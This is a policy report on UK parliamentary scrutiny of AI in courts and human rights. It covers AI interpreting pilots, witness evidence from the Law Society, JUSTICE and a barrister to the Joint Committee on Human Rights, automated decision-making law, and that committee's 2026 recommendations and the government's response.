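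These figures are less reliable than they look. Miller had told the committee that lawyers are reluctant to complain, partly because legal aid does not pay them for the time, and Stott said that nobody had asked him for feedback in about 20 years. Errors that nobody in the room can detect do not lead to appeals either. Even the figure for delays is unclear. The minister's letter gives 0.7% as the share of trials delayed for lack of an interpreter, while the attached response gives it as the share of *ineffective* trials, a much smaller group. Without a reliable measure of how often human interpreters make mistakes, the ministry can't show that AI makes fewer.

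The government accepted that AI had a growing role but pointed to legal and ethical concerns, commercial risks and the need to win over court staff and the public. In the Lords debate on 9 September 2025, Lord Mott, who had asked Miller the question about technology, was disappointed that ministers would not commit to a plan (Parallel Parliament, *Interpreting Services in the Courts (Public Services Committee Report)*, 2025).

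Two weeks later, when the six months ended, Sackman (2025) told the committee in *Six-month update on interpreting services in the courts* that the ministry could not yet publish a plan specific to interpreting. The technology first had to prove reliable, and judges and everyone else involved in the courts had to accept it. This is close to Miller's position, though the ministry did not attribute it to him and had its own reasons for caution.

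The ministry had meanwhile piloted AI interpreting in eight prisons, in about 100 languages and with line-by-line transcripts. It restricted the pilot to non-legal discussions. The Law Society had asked in 2023 for this kind of distinction between work that can be delegated to AI and work that should be left to people. The pilot ended in August 2025, and the ministry was still evaluating it when Sackman wrote. Its new interpreting contracts, due to start in October 2026, require suppliers to help develop and introduce AI.

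## Evidence on human rights and AI regulation, 2025 to 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. The committee says it received more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten oral evidence sessions. The witnesses included Google, Meta, Microsoft, three regulators and the AI minister.

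Dr Janis Wong, who has a doctorate in computer science and used to work at the Alan Turing Institute, represented the Law Society at the hearing of 17 December 2025. Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE and the barrister Louise Hooper gave evidence alongside her. Their answers are in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), a transcript that neither the witnesses nor the members had yet had the chance to correct, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

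### Three problems for regulators

Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chaired the session, asked whether existing law was adequate or the government needed new legislation. Wong described three problems. First, too little regulation would leave justice and human rights without safeguards, but too much could make the UK a "taker as opposed to a maker" of technology. Second, sector-specific regulation, in which each field's existing regulator deals with AI, uses that field's expertise but can leave protection fragmented. Third, AI is hard to define. A very technical definition may make the rules less effective, while a very broad one would cover older machine learning and low-risk tools that there is little desire to regulate.

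She wanted any regulation to rest on principles such as fairness, accountability and explainability, with assessments to check fairness and accountability "in a measurable way". She did not say what the assessments should measure, who should carry them out, or whether Parliament needed to pass an Act. This was vaguer than the Law Society's position in 2023, when it asked the government for firm legislation on high-risk contexts and dangerous capabilities.

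The other two witnesses were more definite. Hooper thought that two private members' bills, from Lord Holmes and Lord Clement-Jones, were a good starting point for a law covering companies and public bodies, though she agreed that the government itself should introduce the bill. Lefley thought Lord Holmes's bill offered a good middle ground on the problem of fragmentation. Existing regulators would keep their fields, and a new AI authority would have a continuing duty to look for gaps between them.

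She gave policing as her example of a gap. JUSTICE had found "a complete wild west", almost the phrase the Lords committee had used in 2022. Forces had no central capacity to test products on police data and often relied on suppliers' marketing claims. They were also writing their own policies on how to use live facial recognition compatibly with human rights.

### Fairness to one person and fairness to a group

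Wong said that an algorithm may be broadly free from bias in each individual decision and still produce a pattern across many decisions that nobody spots.

Hooper told the committee that developers can code for individual fairness or for group fairness, but very rarely for both. She thought they should have to account for that choice. Suppose a benefits office uses software to send every claimant with a risk score above 70 to a fraud investigator. The software treats any two people with the same score alike. But past investigations concentrated on one district, so its residents tend to score higher, and the software refers 12% of them compared with 4% of claimants elsewhere. An official who checks one file at a time will find nothing wrong. The office could equalise the rates by setting a higher threshold for the district, but then it would treat people with the same score differently depending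 on where they live.

This is a good argument for the assessments that Wong wanted, because a complaint from one claimant would not reveal the pattern. As a real example, Lefley said the Home Office had released evidence two weeks earlier that the algorithms police use to match faces in recorded images were 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. Police had been using them for over a year, and a person under arrest had no way of finding out whether such a match had contributed to the case against them.

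### Lessons from the EU AI Act

Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon asked what the UK could learn from the EU AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Wong thought the EU deserved praise for one of the first attempts to recognise AI's harms in law. She listed some of the uses the EU bans, including emotion recognition, social scoring, and certain uses of biometric identification. The Law Society also favoured an approach based on risk and principles if the UK regulated further.

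Wong said organisations were unsure what the Act required of them, including how much AI training they had to give staff, because standards and guidance were missing. The Act also applies to UK organisations that license or deploy AI in the EU, or whose systems' outputs reach the EU, so some of them face these problems too. She expected large law firms to comply with the Act and advise clients on it.

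She came closest to asking for prohibitions when she said that the UK would be departing from the EU on values as well as regulation if it allowed uses of AI that the EU bans.

### Automated decisions before and after the 2025 Act

Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws asked whether the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had struck the right balance on automated decision-making, in which decisions about people are made without meaningful human involvement. Hooper said that campaign groups would say the Act watered down existing protections. Wong argued that informing people about AI was not enough, because data protection law alone does not prevent unethical use. People may not even know that anyone is using AI in their case.

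She told the committee that after the Act "no individual consent is required for ADM" and that organisations could use "a legitimate basis" instead. She probably meant legitimate interests, one of the lawful grounds for using personal data. Her statement is right for many decisions but needs two qualifications, which are easier to see by comparing how the old and new rules treat a single decision.

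The old Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects. An employer could therefore use software to reject a job application that no person had read only if the decision was necessary for a contract, legislation authorised it, or the applicant had given explicit consent. Any one of these was enough, so consent was not always required. As LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) sets out, the applicant could also ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result.

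The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. The employer can now rely on legitimate interests, meaning a genuine business reason that the applicant's interests do not outweigh. It must still tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, ask for a person to intervene, and contest it. But if the software uses especially sensitive data, such as her health records, the old restrictions largely survive, and explicit consent remains one of the few ways to satisfy them. Wong's statement left out this exception. The change also matters less for public authorities, which cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

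If a recruiter looks at the software's score, genuinely considers the application and then rejects it, the decision is not solely automated, and the special safeguards do not apply under either version of the law. Lefley pointed out that the applicant then has no equivalent right to know that AI was involved. LOTI, which works on technology with London's councils, notes that other transparency duties will often cover such cases, at least in the public sector.

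Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. In 2023 the Law Society complained that the law did not define this clearly. Lord Holmes explained that the bill that became the 2025 Act partly addressed the problem by letting ministers define "meaningful human involvement" in regulations, under clause 80. This power could settle the uncertainty, but it could also let a minister lower the standard without a new Act.

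### Redress, lawtech and the courts

Lord Murray of Blidworth raised the "pacing gap", the idea that regulation always lags behind AI. Wong replied that regulation is slow by design and that this is "not a bad thing". She cited a response her colleague Mia Leslie was preparing to the government's plan for an AI Growth Lab, where companies from across the economy could test AI products under supervision. She said regulation need not be a barrier to innovation, because it gives companies legal certainty and can help them adopt technology early. In its January 2026 response to the government, the Law Society asked for clarity instead of deregulation. Wong also wanted an open market for lawtech, partly so that technology could bring legal help to more people.

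Lord Murray cut her off for lack of time and asked who should be liable when AI causes harm. Only Hooper and Lefley answered. Hooper said that US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude many AI-related claims because they could not quantify the risk. She feared that if suppliers had no insurance, the public bodies that bought their products and the taxpayer would end up paying. She wanted the law to divide liability among everyone who builds, supplies and uses a system. Lefley compared this to the law on knives, which restricts who may make, sell and buy them, and what buyers may do with them. The Law Society had asked for strong rules on liability in 2023, but Wong did not tell the committee about this.

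Wong was more optimistic about AI in the courts than the barrister beside her. She thought that it was particularly useful for searching the unstructured material in court bundles, and that it could speed up justice for some clients. She acknowledged that lawyers had misused AI, knowingly or not, and said that the Law Society had updated its guidance on generative AI in September 2025 after several court cases. She also offered to send the committee the Law Society's evidence on court interpreting.

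Hooper had found clear errors in the AI-assisted legal research she did for the hearing. She cited research that put error rates at 17% to 30% even for the best legal research software, though such figures date quickly as models improve. She also wanted the government to try AI first on commercial litigants and others with the power to complain, and to extend it to welfare or criminal cases only if it worked for those groups. Lefley added that most lawtech companies were selling to lawyers, who include the Law Society's members, so the people who most needed help might get none.

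Lefley also warned that AI would bring more computer evidence into court, when the Post Office scandal had shown that defendants could not properly test it. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Law Society had responded to the Ministry of Justice on computer evidence in April 2025, but Wong did not mention this at the hearing. In 2026 it also responded to the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, about the use of AI to prepare court documents.

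### Two requests from each witness

Lord Dholakia ended by asking each witness for two recommendations that the committee could make to the government. Some answers were much more useful to the committee than others.

| Witness | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Lefley, JUSTICE | Make the ATRS mandatory for all public bodies, and tell people when AI has played a part in a decision about them | Require concrete human rights checks, starting with algorithmic impact assessments in the public sector |
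| Hooper, barrister | Combine the two private members' bills | "Be brave" |
| Wong, Law Society | Prioritise solicitors and the legal profession, who can advise and lead by example on responsible use | Consider regulation at home and abroad, and keep leading international discussion of AI, justice and human rights |

Lefley's requests could go almost directly into a bill. Wong's first request concerned whom the government should listen to, and her second asked ministers to continue something they were already doing. A committee that has to write recommendations gets more help from a witness who tells it what the law should require, though the Law Society may have thought its expertise would be most useful once the government had a draft law to discuss.

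### The committee's report

The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 59 findings, including 20 formal recommendations. The main recommendation was a dedicated AI Bill. Ministers had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced any. The committee wanted the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that the UK has signed but not ratified.

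In its report, the committee shared the Law Society's preference for principles and for rules that vary with risk. It wanted broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes of practice. Tools for shopping or simple administration would face light duties. Systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. This requirement goes well beyond the measurable assessments Wong had described.

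The committee also took a firmer line on prohibitions. It wanted to ban subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, with a public consultation on the exact list. These proposals overlap with the EU bans that Wong had listed. But the committee wanted to prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm as well, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control", which Wong had not discussed. This ban would be difficult to enforce unless someone tested systems before release, and the committee found that regulators had no power to do so.

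The committee's proposals on the supply chain are closer to Hooper's evidence than to Wong's. The committee thought that technology companies had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. Under its proposals, developers, suppliers and users would each have a duty to look for and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk. A law firm that buys an AI product would benefit because part of the responsibility would move to the company that built it.

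Wong and the committee differed most clearly on who should regulate AI. Wong had described the merits and dangers of sector-specific regulation without choosing between it and general rules. The committee heard that at least 13 UK regulators had some responsibility for AI but none was dedicated to it, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported. It recommended a single independent statutory body with power to write codes of practice and impose sanctions. People would also raise concerns centrally through this body, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). If both the new body and the Solicitors Regulation Authority wrote rules on legal AI, firms could face the uncertainty that the Law Society had asked the government to reduce.

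The committee wanted stronger rules on automated decision-making in the UK GDPR and clearer safeguards. It concluded that having a "human in the loop" does not in itself amount to meaningful involvement, so the rules would still apply to an employer whose recruiter only clicks "reject". It also wanted organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, which would address Lefley's objection that people cannot challenge a use of AI they do not know about. Wong had made a similar point, but Lefley had framed it as a specific right.

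Several of these ideas had supporters on the committee before Wong spoke. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chaired the committee by the time it reported, called the legal framework "wholly insufficient" at the December hearing. By September 2026 the members included Baroness Hamwee, whose Lords committee had proposed a national body for justice technology in 2022. The special adviser was Karen Yeung, a law professor who had given evidence to the Law Society's commission before 2019. The report's summary closes with a quotation from Lefley, another witness on Wong's panel: "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights."

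### The government's response

The government's reply was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The letter asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an AI Bill with mandatory duties, prohibitions and an independent regulator. Its signatories include JUSTICE and Public Law Project but not the Law Society, though a professional body may have many reasons not to join a campaign letter.

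Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence to the inquiry in February and gained the right to attend Cabinet in July. His letter to a Commons committee nine days after the report came out gave some idea of the government's thinking. Narayan (2026) described the safety and security of the British people as the government's "overriding priority" and said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not mention human rights or promise a bill.

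In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. These powers could partly fill the gap in testing that the Joint Committee had found. A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed liability, redress and statutory access to models among the gaps in UK law.
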